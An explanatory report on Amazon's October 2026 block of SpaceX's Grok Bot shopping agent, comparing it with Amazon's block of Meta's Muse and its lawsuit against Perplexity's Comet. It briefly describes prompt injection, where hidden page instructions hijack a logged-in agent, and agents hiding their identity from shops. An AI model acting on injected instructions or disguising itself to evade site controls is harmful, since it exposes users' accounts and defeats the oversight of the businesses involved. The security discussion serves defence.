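# Amazon's block on SpaceX's Grok Bot shopping agent, October 2026

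## What Grok Bot is and how an AI agent shops online

On 15 October 2026, users of Grok Bot, a paid AI agent from Elon Musk's company SpaceX, reported that Amazon was refusing orders the agent tried to place for them. 字母榜's *亚马逊，Agent最严厉的父亲* (2026), a Chinese news feature, describes one user's screenshot of a warning from Amazon that an unauthorised AI agent was still accessing its store, in breach of terms the user had accepted. Also on 15 October, Musk promised that SpaceX would cover losses from the agent's mistakes.

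Grok Bot does many other jobs, but in this dispute it acted as a shopping agent, an AI system that searches online shops, chooses products and places orders on a person's behalf. Amazon has its own shopping agents, but it objects to third-party agents, which are run by a company other than the shop.

### The product

In February 2026, SpaceX bought xAI, Musk's AI company, and acquired the social network X with it (Mullick, *Elon Musk hints at launching Amazon competitor*, 2026). The AI business was called SpaceXAI until October, when Musk announced that it would become SpaceXSI, so both names appear in Grok Bot's documents.

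Grok Bot came out in beta on 11 August 2026. The launch post, SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), gives examples from office work: one Bot updates sales records from call notes, another processes invoices that arrive by email, and a third reproduces a software bug and files the ticket. One account can run several Bots at once. A Bot operates websites through a browser, as a person does, so it can use sites, including shops, that offer no special connection for software. *亚马逊封禁AI代理Grok Bot 马斯克快速回应* (2026), a report from the Chinese newswire 财联社, lists placing orders and making returns among its tasks. The user whose complaint Musk answered on 15 October had set one Bot aside for Amazon returns.

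Grok Bot's browser normally runs in Cursor's cloud, not on the user's own phone or laptop. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, was merging with SpaceXAI when the agent launched, according to The Next Web's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot as the agent race moves to office work*. Each user gets a cloud computer isolated from other users' machines, and the phone and desktop apps are only for chat, review and approvals, as Cursor's *Grok Bot for Teams and Enterprise* explains. Work continues while the laptop is closed, and the browser keeps its cookies and logins from one task to the next, according to SpaceXSI's *Use the computer and apps*. As a result, a Bot's visits to a shop usually come from a data centre, and a Bot that has logged in once tends to stay logged in.

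Grok Bot has no subscription of its own. Three days before the reports about Amazon, the company began selling a bundle of the Grok chatbot, Grok Bot, Cursor and X's paid features. SpaceXSI's *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026) listed the Plus plan at $8 a month and Premium at $30. The top plan, Ultra, costs $200, according to GadgetBond's *The X Subscription bundles Grok, Cursor, and X Premium into one plan* (2026). SpaceXSI's *Frequently asked questions* stated in November that the agent comes only with Premium and the plans above it, so most new customers pay at least $30 a month to use it. The subscription includes a weekly allowance shared across Grok Bot, Cursor and the Grok apps. Once the allowance runs out, the user pays from prepaid credit.

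Grok Bot runs partly on other companies' models. On 7 October, Musk announced that SpaceX would use "the best back end model for any given task", and named Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the image generator Midjourney and the music generator Suno (Constantin, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*, 2026). He did not say which tasks each would handle. Users cannot choose the model, and the app does not show which one handled a request, so they cannot tell whose model chose a purchase.

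Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, told analysts on 20 October that Grok Bot had reached 800,000 paid weekly users earlier that month, double the September number. *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported the figure on 3 November. Businesses were the fastest-growing group and used the agent for IT, sales, marketing and engineering, so the total is a poor measure of how many people shop with it. Growth also raises costs, because an agent takes many steps to handle one request and each step uses computing power. On 1 November Musk wrote that the cost of serving Grok Bot had been "unsustainably high relative to revenue".

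### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a user asks Grok Bot to buy a replacement filter for a coffee machine for under $20. The message travels from the app to the cloud computer. The shop doesn't see the message, and nobody has yet used any credentials (the password, login session or card details that let an agent act in a customer's account). The user can also set limits at this stage. SpaceX advises users to state where the Bot must stop, and gives purchases as one example. Users can also add a standing rule that the Bot must ask first. A separate model, Auto Review, checks actions before they run and can hold one back for approval.

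Next the Bot opens the shop's website, types a query and reads the results. The shop can observe the Bot from this point on. Each page request comes from a network address and carries a user agent string, the short text a browser or program sends to identify itself, along with any cookies the shop has previously stored in that browser. The shop can also log the searches and clicks and their timing. If the browser is still signed in from an earlier task, the cookie ties all of this to a particular customer; otherwise the visitor is anonymous. The shop cannot see why the visitor passed over the first six filters, or whether a human ever looked at them.

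The Bot has to be logged in to an account to order from it, and SpaceX changed how login worked during the autumn. The 23 October version of SpaceXSI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*, dated eight days after the reports about Amazon, told users to handle passwords, two-factor codes and payment confirmations themselves. The user opened the Bot's cloud computer, took control, typed the required information and handed control back. The Bot could also show a form in the chat and copy the user's answers, including login details, into the page.

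By 23 November, SpaceXSI's revised *Approvals, security, and privacy* described Vault, a store for logins and cards. The Bot now tries a login from Vault first, then one from a connected password manager such as 1Password, and only then asks the user through a secure form. Software fills in the password without showing it to the AI model.

Either way, the shop receives the correct password for a real account and returns a session cookie, which stays in the browser on the cloud computer. The shop then uses the cookie to recognize the account, so a machine in Cursor's cloud can act in it until the session ends, even if only the user knows the password. All the Bots on that user's account share the browser, so they can all use the login.

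The Bot needs no new credentials to fill the basket. When it clicks a filter, the shop records that against the customer's account, as it would for anyone. The user can watch a live preview of the Bot's screen or do something else while it works.

Many customers have a card on file with the shop. The shop already holds the details, so once logged in, the Bot only has to press the order button. Without a card on file, the Bot must get a card number from somewhere. 字母榜 recounts that one Grok Bot user sent the agent a photo of a credit card, and it booked a flight. In its November instructions, SpaceX tells users to keep payment details out of the chat and offers Vault for them. But Vault protects cards less than it protects passwords. In the Grok Bot app, the Bot can see a saved card's number and security code because it has to type them at checkout. It also uses a saved card without asking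 for approval each time. SpaceXSI advises anyone who wants to approve every payment not to save the card.

A digital wallet can keep the customer's usual card out of the transaction. Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe, can issue an agent a one-time-use card backed by the cards and bank accounts the user has saved there, as Hill explains in *Giving agents the ability to pay*. When the shop has a regular card form, a one-time number is the default, according to Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*. Link lists Grok Bot among the agents it works with, and lets the user approve either each amount or a whole budget. The shop gets a working card number, a delivery address and an order from its own customer, none of which shows whether a person or a program filled in the form. If the bank asks to verify the card, the Bot passes the browser back to the user.

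If the filter doesn't fit, the remedy is an ordinary return, because an approval covers an action before it happens and can't reverse a finished order. The Bot opens the order history, selects the item, gives a reason and files the request, and the shop sees a return from the customer's account. The Bot needs the same login session for this as it did for the purchase. If a shop blocks an agent from its site after a sale, the customer therefore has to handle the return by hand, as happened to the user with the returns Bot.

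### Four ways to keep an agent out

A shop that does not want AI agents buying from it can ask them to stay away in its robots.txt file, detect and block them, ban them in its customer contract, or sue the company behind them. Only blocking directly stops a purchase, because the other methods depend on someone choosing to comply.

Robots.txt is a public file in which a website's operator asks named automated programs to stay out of all or part of the site. It is mainly meant for crawlers, programs that fetch web pages automatically for search engines, for AI training or to answer users' questions. A crawler that complies reads the file first and skips the pages closed to it, but the file cannot block a crawler whose maker ignores it. Amazon's robots.txt asks programs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, among others, to stay out. The file is even less effective against an agent that works through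 a browser, because ordinary browsers do not check robots.txt and the agent will do so only if its maker has built in that step.

Technical refusal happens on the shop's side, where the server can decline to answer. The difficulty is to tell agents from people, and shops have roughly four kinds of evidence:

- **The declared name.** If a program identifies itself in its user agent string, the shop can refuse it at once. But the string is a self-description, and a shop that relies on it alone depends on the program's honesty.
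- **The network address.** This can show whether a visit comes from a home connection or a data centre. SpaceXSI warns Grok Bot's users that some sites block traffic from cloud computers.
- **Browser traits.** A browser gives away a good deal about its version, settings and screen, and sometimes that software is controlling it.
- **Behaviour.** Shops can look at the pace of clicks, the order of pages and the number of requests.

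None of these signals proves that a visitor is a bot. Many people browse through company networks that route traffic through data centres, and some shoppers click very fast. A shop can weigh several signals together, then respond with a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to separate humans from machines), a warning page or a refusal. It can block access to just the checkout or to the whole site.

Stricter detection catches more agents but also more customers. In August, TechSpot's *Amazon blocked some shoppers from seeing reviews* (2026) reported that some genuine shoppers had lost access to product reviews. Amazon confirmed that its safeguards against unauthorised scraping, the bulk copying of pages, can affect such shoppers. SpaceX's stated policy is that when a site turns Grok Bot away, the Bot should hand the step to the user and not try to bypass the check.

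A shop's contract binds the customer. Amazon's is called the Conditions of Use, and people accept it by using the store. If a shop's terms forbid unauthorised agents, a customer who sends one breaches them, even though another company built and runs the agent. The warning in the screenshot of 15 October relied on this reasoning and reminded the user of terms already accepted. The terms cannot stop an agent from clicking, but they give the shop grounds to warn the customer or act against the account. That puts the pressure on the shopper, who may not know how the agent presents itself to the shop.

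A shop can sue the agent's maker. In the United States, the obvious statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against accessing computers without authorization. A court can issue a preliminary injunction, an order that binds a party while the case is still going on, but the agent stops only if its maker obeys the order and switches it off for that site. A lawsuit also takes longer than a block on the shop's own server, which takes effect as soon as the shop turns it on. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser has a built-in shopping assistant, in November 2025. It won a preliminary injunction in March 2026 and lost it on appeal in August.

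## Amazon's block on Grok Bot and Musk's promise to cover losses

Amazon seems to have combined two of these methods against Grok Bot. Its site stopped the agent, and the on-screen warning cited the Conditions of Use. None of the coverage quotes Amazon on Grok Bot. The evidence is a handful of posts on X from 15 October, Musk's replies to them, and news articles based on both.

### The order of events

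Musk's promise to cover losses and the complaints about Amazon came on the same day, which could make one look like a response to the other. Two of Musk's posts can be timed to the second because X includes the posting time in each post's ID. Dividing the ID by 4,194,304 (2 to the power of 22), dropping the remainder and adding 1,288,834,974,657 gives the time in milliseconds since the start of 1970.

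Musk posted his promise to cover losses at 05:57:20 UTC on 15 October, according to the timestamp encoded in the post's ID (2110610960474079445). The ID of his post "Maybe we should start a competitor to Amazon" (2110715556328579219) gives a time of 12:52:58 UTC, just under seven hours later.

The first complaint is harder to date because the news articles give neither its number nor its time, but it came before 12:53. Anadolu Ajansı's *Elon Musk, Amazon'a rakip bir girişim başlatma fikrini gündeme getirdi*, a report from Turkey's state news agency, reproduces the user's post that Musk answered at that time. The user wrote that Amazon was stopping Grok Bots from ordering, and that Musk's answer was to have the Bot shop somewhere else. Musk had therefore responded to the block early enough for this user to read his response and write about it before 12:53.

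字母榜 dates the first screenshot to 15 October without giving a time zone, so the screenshot's earliest possible time is uncertain. In Beijing, where the article appeared, 15 October began at 16:00 UTC on 14 October, almost fourteen hours before Musk's promise.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 October, 05:57 | Musk promises that SpaceX will cover certain losses |
| Unknown, but before 12:53 | A user posts a screenshot of Amazon's warning |
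| Unknown, but before 12:53 | Musk advises Grok Bot users to buy from other shops |
| After Musk's advice, before 12:53 | A user, apparently a different one, writes about the block and about a Bot that handles Amazon returns |
| 15 October, 12:53 | Musk quotes that post and suggests starting a rival to Amazon |

News of the block came after the promise, but the sources don't show that the block itself, or even the first complaint, did. *Elon Musk da garantías sobre Grok que SpaceX no considera* (2026), published at 11:45 UTC by the Spanish-language technology site RedUSERS, discussed the promise and an earlier Grok Bot mishap, but not Amazon. This weakly suggests that few people had heard of the block by then.

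Amazon could have started the block hours or days before the first complaint, because a customer would find out only when the Bot next tried to shop. The block was probably fairly new, though, since one of the two users already had a Bot that only handled Amazon returns, and few people would keep such a Bot if it had never worked.

No source suggests that Amazon acted because of Musk's promise. Musk was replying to someone who had booked a flight, and his post didn't mention Amazon.

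### What users saw

字母榜, which gives the fullest account, reports that the Bot could no longer access the site at all after Amazon's warning appeared. This is much more restrictive than a failed checkout, because the Bot also can't compare prices or check on a delivery.

Anadolu Ajansı printed Amazon's warning in Turkish. Translated back into English, it says roughly that continued access by an unauthorised AI agent violates the Amazon Conditions of Use that its customers have accepted. The original probably begins "continued access by an unauthorised", because Kitson (2026), in *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent*, quoted those words three weeks earlier from the automatic message that Amazon was showing to users of Muse, Meta's agent.

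If Amazon showed both groups the same text, it was a standard notice, and the screenshot doesn't show whether Amazon singled out Grok Bot. A general filter for traffic that looks automated might have blocked it.

The key word in the notice is "unauthorised". The user had authorised the Bot, in the ordinary sense, by asking it to shop and letting it into the account, but under the notice the Bot needs Amazon's permission.

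The notice relies on the contract, as Amazon did against Muse in September. *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026) gives two reasons for that approach: Muse had no user agent that Amazon could list in robots.txt, and Amazon could no longer use the CFAA. Amazon had lost its injunction against Perplexity the month before, but 字母榜 reports that the court left it free to enforce its own terms. The second reason applies equally to Grok Bot. The first may also apply, depending on how Grok Bot identifies itself to websites, which none of the coverage describes.

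No source found so far explains how Amazon detected the agent. The Bot's browser runs in Cursor's cloud, so its network address is an obvious suspect, but that is a guess. The possible methods would have different effects:

- If Amazon refused the cloud's addresses, every Grok Bot would fail, and so would a user who took over the Bot's browser and tried to finish the order by hand.
- If Amazon judged by behaviour, some Bots would get through and others wouldn't, depending on the task.
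- If Amazon flagged the customer's login session, the trouble might follow the customer from one device to another.

A few careful tests with different accounts could have told these apart. None of the articles describes one.

The user with the returns Bot asked whether others would change shops for their Bot. In Anadolu Ajansı's version of the post, the user is following the situation closely but doesn't report a failed return. A block on returns can only be inferred from the fact that a Bot can't file a return if it can't open the site. According to 字母榜, Musk told users that the internet has plenty of other shops and that the Bot might find lower prices there. That advice may help with the next purchase, but it doesn't help with returns, because goods bought from Amazon have to go back to Amazon.

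### What Musk promised

Musk's promise followed a post by the user who had sent Grok Bot a photo of a credit card. According to RedUSERS, the user was booking a flight, found the airline's website confusing and was pleased at how much time the Bot had saved. Musk shared the post and commented "This works well." He then promised that SpaceX "will make you whole" if Grok Bot "makes a mistake with a purchase or leaks your card", adding in brackets "never happened yet". The English text appears in *Empresa de Musk promete reembolsar quem tiver compras erradas feitas pelo Grok* (2026), from the Brazilian news site Jornal 24 Horas.

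Making someone whole means restoring them to their financial position before the loss. On that reading, the promise covers two kinds of loss.

One possible loss comes from a purchase the Bot gets wrong. If it orders a coffee filter that doesn't fit the machine and the shop takes it back, the user loses at most the return postage. A flight booked for the wrong date could cost far more, because many cheap tickets are non-refundable.

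The other is a leaked card, where the loss would be whatever thieves spend, less anything the bank refunds. Jornal 24 Horas points out that Musk set no limit and didn't say whether SpaceX would replace money stolen with leaked card details. His words, taken at face value, suggest that it would.

Disputes would probably be about what counts as a mistake. Buying a filter for the wrong machine clearly does. It is less clear whether the Bot has made a mistake if it buys the right filter for $19 when another shop had it for $12, or if it shows the user the wrong filter and the user approves the order. Musk didn't address any of these cases.

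Musk's promise, as worded, does not cover several kinds of loss. SpaceX would owe nothing to a user who misses a discount or a return deadline because Amazon blocked the Bot, or to a user whose account Amazon restricts for sending an agent.

The promise also does not cover other private data, which matters because Grok Bot had already exposed some. A week before the promise, Ancell (2026) reported in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* that the agent had revealed the bank balances and spending of Shane Mac, a chief executive, in his company's workplace chat. Ancell traced the leak to agents that shared one cloud computer. RedUSERS, which names the company as the software firm XMTP Labs, reports that the Bot mixed up two channels with similar names, and the two explanations could both be true.

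The leak in Mac's case exposed account information, not a card number, so it doesn't contradict Musk's "never happened yet". But it is similar enough to a card leak to make that phrase less reassuring. Musk's promise to cover losses would not have helped Mac, who had no faulty purchase or stolen money to claim for.

### Whether a user could collect

Musk announced no claims procedure, form or deadline, and did not say what evidence a user would need. RedUSERS reported that SpaceX had been asked about the promise and had not confirmed it, but the article came out less than six hours after Musk's post, so the lack of confirmation proves little. Jornal 24 Horas said there were no reports yet of anyone receiving compensation, which also proves little so soon after the post.

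SpaceX's written terms reportedly conflict with Musk's promise. According to RedUSERS, SpaceX, Meta and OpenAI all hold users responsible for what agents do on their behalf, and Grok's rules do not mention refunds. Jornal 24 Horas also found nothing about the promise in the terms.

SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) had been in force for three days by then. It is dated 12 October, the day the X Subscription went on sale, and replaced a version from 11 September. SpaceXSI reserves the right to modify the terms, so it could add the promise at any time, but no such change appears in the coverage.

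Even the opening of the terms shows how hard a claim might be. The user's agreement is with SpaceXAI LLC, a Nevada company, but Musk made the promise in SpaceX's name. Disputes go to a court in Tarrant County or Wichita County, Texas, unless the law of the user's country forbids it. Users also give up the right to bring a class action, as far as the law allows. Almost no customer would sue over a $20 filter that SpaceX refused to pay for, because they would have to sue alone, probably in Texas, based on a post on X.

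For small sums, then, the promise depends on SpaceX's goodwill. SpaceX may keep it, because Musk made it in public and refusing an obvious case would look bad for a product that SpaceX wants people to trust with their payment cards.

The consumer terms also don't cover businesses, which have separate enterprise terms, and residents of the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland are partly covered by their own terms. Musk didn't distinguish between these groups in his post, so a company whose Bot ordered the wrong laptops could read the promise as applying to it.

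Musk wrote "This works well" about a booking made by sending the Bot a photo of a card, but by November SpaceX's instructions told users to keep payment details out of the chat. If a user follows Musk's example and the card details leak, it is unclear whether SpaceX would honour his promise to cover losses or rely on its written warning.

### Why refunds do not settle a shop's concerns

*Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency when it blocked Muse in September. If Amazon has the same concerns about Grok Bot, even a generous, well-run refund scheme from SpaceX would not address them. Refunds would not make the Bot identify itself more clearly to Amazon, and the customer's login would still sit in a browser on a cloud computer that Amazon doesn't control.

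When an agent makes a mistake, the shop also bears the cost of answering the complaint, taking the parcel back and checking whether the goods can be resold. Musk promised to compensate the user but not the shop.

The promise could add to those costs. People who expect SpaceX to pay for errors have less reason to check an order before it goes through, which would probably lead to more returns. But a customer who gets money from SpaceX also has less reason to dispute the charge with the bank, which would spare the shop some trouble. There are no figures for either effect.

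SpaceX could have offered shops something more useful than Musk's promise to cover losses, such as an agent that identifies itself or a contact for faulty orders. But in its notice, Amazon treats authorisation as its own decision, so these steps would have helped only if Amazon agreed.

### How good the evidence is

The block is probably real, but the public evidence for it is thin. Mullick, writing on 15 October, attributed the report to one X user. Anadolu Ajansı wrote more broadly that users trying to order through Grok Bot were getting the warning. The 财联社 headline states the ban as fact, but the article attributes the news to user feedback.

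These articles all draw on the same few posts, so they don't independently confirm one another. The user with the screenshot saw the warning, but the user with the returns Bot may have been repeating what others had posted, so there could be only one first-hand witness.

The personal finance site Moneywise asked Amazon and Musk for comment, and neither replied. Several articles include Amazon's objections to outside agents, but these concern Meta's Muse and could be mistaken for an explanation of the Grok Bot block. Mullick took them from India Today, which was citing GeekWire's reporting. Amazon gave the press its reasons for blocking Muse, and before the block it had asked Meta to remove Amazon from the assistant. None of the coverage mentions a similar request to SpaceX.

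Three things still make the users' account believable. The warning closely matches the one Muse users had seen, and a hoaxer would have had to know that text. Amazon had blocked a comparable agent less than a month earlier. Musk, whose company runs Grok Bot and could check whether its orders were failing, treated the complaint as true. This last point is the weakest because Musk may only have been reacting to what he read.

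The extent of the block is much less certain. Nobody has published how many Grok Bot users tried to shop on Amazon or how many failed. One screenshot could result from either a ban on every Grok Bot or a filter that caught some of them.

财联社 wrongly reported that Amazon had also sued over Google's and OpenAI's AI assistants. No other account describes such a lawsuit, though they differ on what Amazon had already blocked. 字母榜 reported the same day that Amazon had blocked those companies' shopping agents. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) describes Amazon barring OpenAI's crawlers, including the one that fetches live information for ChatGPT. According to the headline of TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon was planning to block Google's and OpenAI's agents. The suit over a shopping agent was against Perplexity, and 财联社 mentions it separately in the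 same sentence as the error, so the mistake may have come from a loose translation of "took action against".

财联社 also says Spotify opened all its online stores to AI agents in September. It almost certainly meant Shopify, which provides online stores for merchants. Jornal 24 Horas made a smaller mistake when it wrote that SpaceX would refund errors immediately, since Musk gave no timetable.

Coverage of the block ends on 16 October, with no later statement from Amazon and no report that it had let the agent back in, so it is unknown whether the block still held in November and December. Сизов (2026), in *Ілон Маск обмежує ліміти Grok Bot через «неприйнятно високі» витрати*, links to a later post in which Musk was still promoting the agent as a way to buy presents for the family. The post's ID number dates it to 20:23 UTC on 1 November, about ten minutes before he complained about the cost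 of running Grok Bot.

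## Amazon's block on Meta's Muse and the reasons it gave

Twenty-five days before the complaints about Grok Bot, Amazon blocked a very similar agent, Meta's Muse, and told reporters why.

Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. Like Grok Bot, it runs on a computer in the cloud, operates websites through a browser and keeps working after the user closes the app. Unlike Grok Bot, it is free for most uses. Deutscher (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse agent from shopping on users’ behalf*, reported more than 730,000 downloads within five days. By 18 September, Muse had overtaken ChatGPT as the most popular free app in Apple's App Store.

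Amazon first asked Meta to leave its store out of Muse, and Meta refused. MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026) mentions more than one request. The correspondence isn't public, so it is unknown whether Amazon offered any terms on which Muse could have stayed.

Amazon blocked Muse on the evening of Sunday, 20 September, twelve days after the launch, and Bishop published the news at 11:05 that night. Muse users who tried to shop saw a warning about the Conditions of Use, similar to the one a Grok Bot user posted in October. According to 字母榜, Muse then had trouble even browsing Amazon's products. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amazon was also renewing its lawsuit over Comet at the time.

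### Three complaints and a rule

Gruber (2026), in *Amazon Blocks Meta’s Muse AI Assistant*, quotes Bishop's summary of Amazon's case, which has three parts:

- Meta had not told Amazon that Muse would use its store.
- Muse did not identify itself while browsing.
- Muse appeared to capture and store customers' credentials, which Amazon said could create privacy and security risks.

Amazon could cite its own terms on identification. Deutscher explains that the terms require an agent to include identifying text in its HTTP requests, the messages a browser sends to ask for each page. The user agent string exists for this purpose.

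Amazon also objected to how much of a customer's account Muse could see. If the user asks, Muse can open account pages and the purchase history, and a purchase history can reveal a medical condition or a relative's address. According to the GeekWire report that Deutscher quotes, Amazon believes this "amounts to an undisclosed third party moving through customer accounts".

Amazon's spokesperson, whom 字母榜 names as Lara Hendrickson, said that apps that buy from other businesses on a customer's behalf should "operate openly" and let each business decide whether it wants to take part. She compared such apps to food delivery apps, which work with restaurants, and online travel agencies, which work with airlines.

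Amazon had already stated this rule in almost the same words about Comet, during its dispute with Perplexity. In that statement, Amazon also made a comparison with delivery services and the stores they shop from, and complained that Comet gave customers a much worse shopping experience.

The comparisons are weaker than they look. A food delivery app usually shows the menu, takes the customer's money and passes the order on, so the restaurant may know little about the customer. Muse orders through the customer's own Amazon account, so Amazon still gets their name, address and payment. That makes Muse closer to a personal assistant. Gruber objects that a human assistant told to buy something on Amazon would just buy it, and Amazon seemingly couldn't stop them. But he thinks it is normal for a company to block unauthorised software, and suspects that Meta would do the same to an agent on Facebook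 or Instagram.

The comparison to a human assistant is also imperfect, mainly because of scale. Meta's cloud holds logins for a great many people, while an assistant keeps only one employer's passwords, so a single flaw in Meta's system could expose many Amazon accounts.

Gruber also guesses that Amazon doesn't want Meta collecting data on what people buy. In its launch post, Meta (2026) promised not to share users' conversations, or the data on their cloud computers, with its advertising systems. But Meta can train AI models on users' interactions with Muse unless they opt out. Meta didn't specify whether those interactions include Amazon order pages that Muse has opened.

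### What Meta said about passwords

According to 字母榜, Meta replied that Muse cannot directly see passwords or payment details, which are kept in protected storage. Meta had already said this in its launch post, twelve days before the block. It may have repeated the assurance afterwards, or journalists may have quoted the earlier statement alongside Amazon's complaint.

According to Meta, any password a user shares goes into secure storage on that user's cloud computer, even if the user types it into the browser by hand. Muse can then use the password without seeing it. A separate agent called Sentinel runs on the same machine and must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet. Muse also checks with the user before making a purchase.

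Muse pays with Link, the wallet that also works with Grok Bot. According to Stripe, more than a million businesses accept Link directly. Elsewhere, Muse uses a single-use card number from Link. That number protects the customer's real card but does little about Amazon's complaint. The login matters much more there, because an agent logged in to an account with a saved card doesn't need a card number.

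Amazon complained that Muse seemed to capture and store credentials. Meta said that it does store them, but that the AI model can't read them. These statements are compatible, although TechSpot thought Amazon's claims partly contradicted Meta's assurances.

Amazon had reason to write "appears", because it can see a correct password arriving from a data centre and a session that stays open, but it can't see inside Meta's storage. Meta's own description supports Amazon on the narrow point that customers' logins were stored on Meta's machines.

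Deutscher notes that Meta could also still, in theory, access the data in each user's copy of Muse. Meta was testing a version called Muse Confidential VM, encrypted with a key that only the user holds, and planned to release it later in 2026.

Even if the password is hidden from the model, a malicious web page can contain hidden instructions that an agent mistakes for its user's, and an agent already logged in to Amazon needs no password to act on them. The security company Trail of Bits demonstrated attacks of this general kind on browsers with built-in agents. Its *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that, without proper isolation, attackers can use such an agent to reach any data the browser can reach. The main recommendation is to extend the same-origin policy, the browser rule that stops one website from reading another's data, to agents.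 The work shows that Amazon's security concern was reasonable and that engineers have ways to reduce the risk, but it came out eight months before Muse and names no products, so it doesn't show that Muse has the flaw.

### Which complaints better engineering could meet

Identification would be the easiest problem to fix. Meta could add Muse's name to the user agent string. Because anyone can copy a name, Meta could also sign each request cryptographically so Amazon could verify who sent it.

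A named agent is easier to refuse. 字母榜 lists GoogleAgent-Shopping, which is clearly named, among the programs that Amazon asks to stay out in its robots.txt. Meta therefore had little to gain from identifying Muse unless Amazon promised something in return.

Meta could only partly address the complaint about credentials. Encryption with keys held by the user would keep Meta from reading the data, and stronger isolation would limit what a hijacked agent could do, but the login would still sit on a computer that Amazon doesn't control. A fuller fix would need Amazon's help. For example, Amazon could let customers give an agent a limited pass that they could cancel at any time. The pass could allow orders under $50 but block access to the order history, and customers would never need to give Meta their Amazon password. Many websites already offer something similar for apps that read a user's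 calendar.

Amazon also complained that Meta hadn't told it about Muse. The lack of notice was moot by 20 September, since Amazon already knew enough about Muse to have asked for its removal. Its remaining objection was that it "never agreed to any of it", in Bishop's words. Meta can't secure that agreement through engineering. This part of Amazon's case amounts to a right of refusal, because under Hendrickson's rule Amazon could turn Muse away even if the agent identified itself on every page, kept every login under the user's own key and never bought the wrong thing.

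Amazon's request to Meta also suggests that identification and password storage were not the whole problem. Journalists report that Amazon asked Meta to take it out of Muse altogether. If those two issues had been its only concerns, Amazon might have first asked for Muse to identify itself and store passwords more safely. The evidence is not conclusive, because Amazon may have raised those points privately.

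Buyer protection didn't prevent the block either. According to Meta, Muse was the first AI agent covered by Link's purchase protections. On eligible purchases, they cover loss, damage and price drops, and returns are free. These protections were more specific than the promise Musk made for Grok Bot in October.

The refusal may not be permanent. On 29 October Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told analysts that "we anticipate working with horizontal agents", meaning general assistants that work across many shops. *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jassy expects Amazon's own assistant to remain the main one in its store. He didn't name Muse, but said that outside agents had attracted few shoppers so far. He called the experience "still not great" and thought it no more convenient than going straight to a shop. Inconvenience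 is an odd reason for a block, because customers who find an agent inconvenient can stop using it.

Herrera (2026) reports in *Amazon CEO says shopping agents like Meta's Muse 'not great'* that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had also left room for a deal a week earlier. He said that not every company wants to be an early adopter and that Meta would work with shops on terms that suit them. If the two companies negotiate, they will probably discuss money as well as safety. Herrera considers Muse a threat to Amazon's advertising income, which Amazon did not mention in its three complaints.

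Amazon had little reason to hurry in September, when shopping through agents was still rare. Kitson judged that blocking them would hardly affect its total sales. The effect may have grown since then. By late October, according to Zuckerberg's figures in Herrera's article, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse. More than a quarter of its users shopped with it, and their average purchase was more than $200. Zuckerberg didn't say how many of those purchases would otherwise have gone to Amazon.

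### Why robots.txt was no help

Amazon had already tried to keep Meta's software out in August 2025, when it added bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and Mistral to its robots.txt file, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (2025). Those entries targeted crawlers and did not affect Muse.

Manic points out that Muse had no name of its own for Amazon to list. Amazon could have used the asterisk, which covers every program that has no entry of its own, but using it to close the whole store would also have blocked any search engine without an entry.

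EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes that robots.txt isn't legally binding, so even a perfect entry would have depended on Meta's cooperation. Meta had already refused a direct request to stay out of the store, and it had no obvious reason to honour the same request in a text file.

Computer-hacking law had also become a poor option for Amazon after an appeals court ruled for Perplexity in August (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). That left the customer contract and a technical block. It is not known how Amazon recognised an agent that didn't give its name.

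### How far the complaints fit Grok Bot

On the known facts, the lack of consent also applies to Grok Bot. Amazon's warning called the agent unauthorised, so Amazon either hadn't agreed to it or no longer did. No source covers whether SpaceX told Amazon in advance. It probably didn't, because a bot that works through an ordinary browser needs no arrangement with the shop.

Amazon's complaint about credentials would fit Grok Bot well, though there is no record of Amazon making it against SpaceX. Grok Bot's cloud browser stays logged in between tasks, and in October the Bot could also handle login details that users typed into a form. Payment cards looked more exposed than with Muse, because Grok Bot can read a card saved in its app, while Meta says Muse can't see payment methods. If Amazon thought Muse's arrangements were risky, it would probably be no happier with Grok Bot's.

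Amazon's concern about third parties accessing customer accounts would also apply to Grok Bot. One user had a Bot dedicated to Amazon returns, which would routinely have to open the user's order history.

It is unknown whether Grok Bot identifies itself to websites. Amazon's block doesn't settle the question, because Amazon could have detected the bot even if it gave no name. A Grok Bot subscriber with a website could find out by sending the bot to the site and checking the server log for the name it gives.

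## Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity over the Comet browser

Amazon's engineers studied network traffic and browser data until they could distinguish ordinary customers from the agent in Comet, the browser made by the AI search company Perplexity. In November 2025, Amazon told a federal court that the agent sent the same user agent string as Google Chrome. Nine months later, the lawsuit, *Amazon.com Services v. Perplexity AI*, led to the first ruling by a US appeals court on AI agents and the CFAA, according to *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

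### A year of requests

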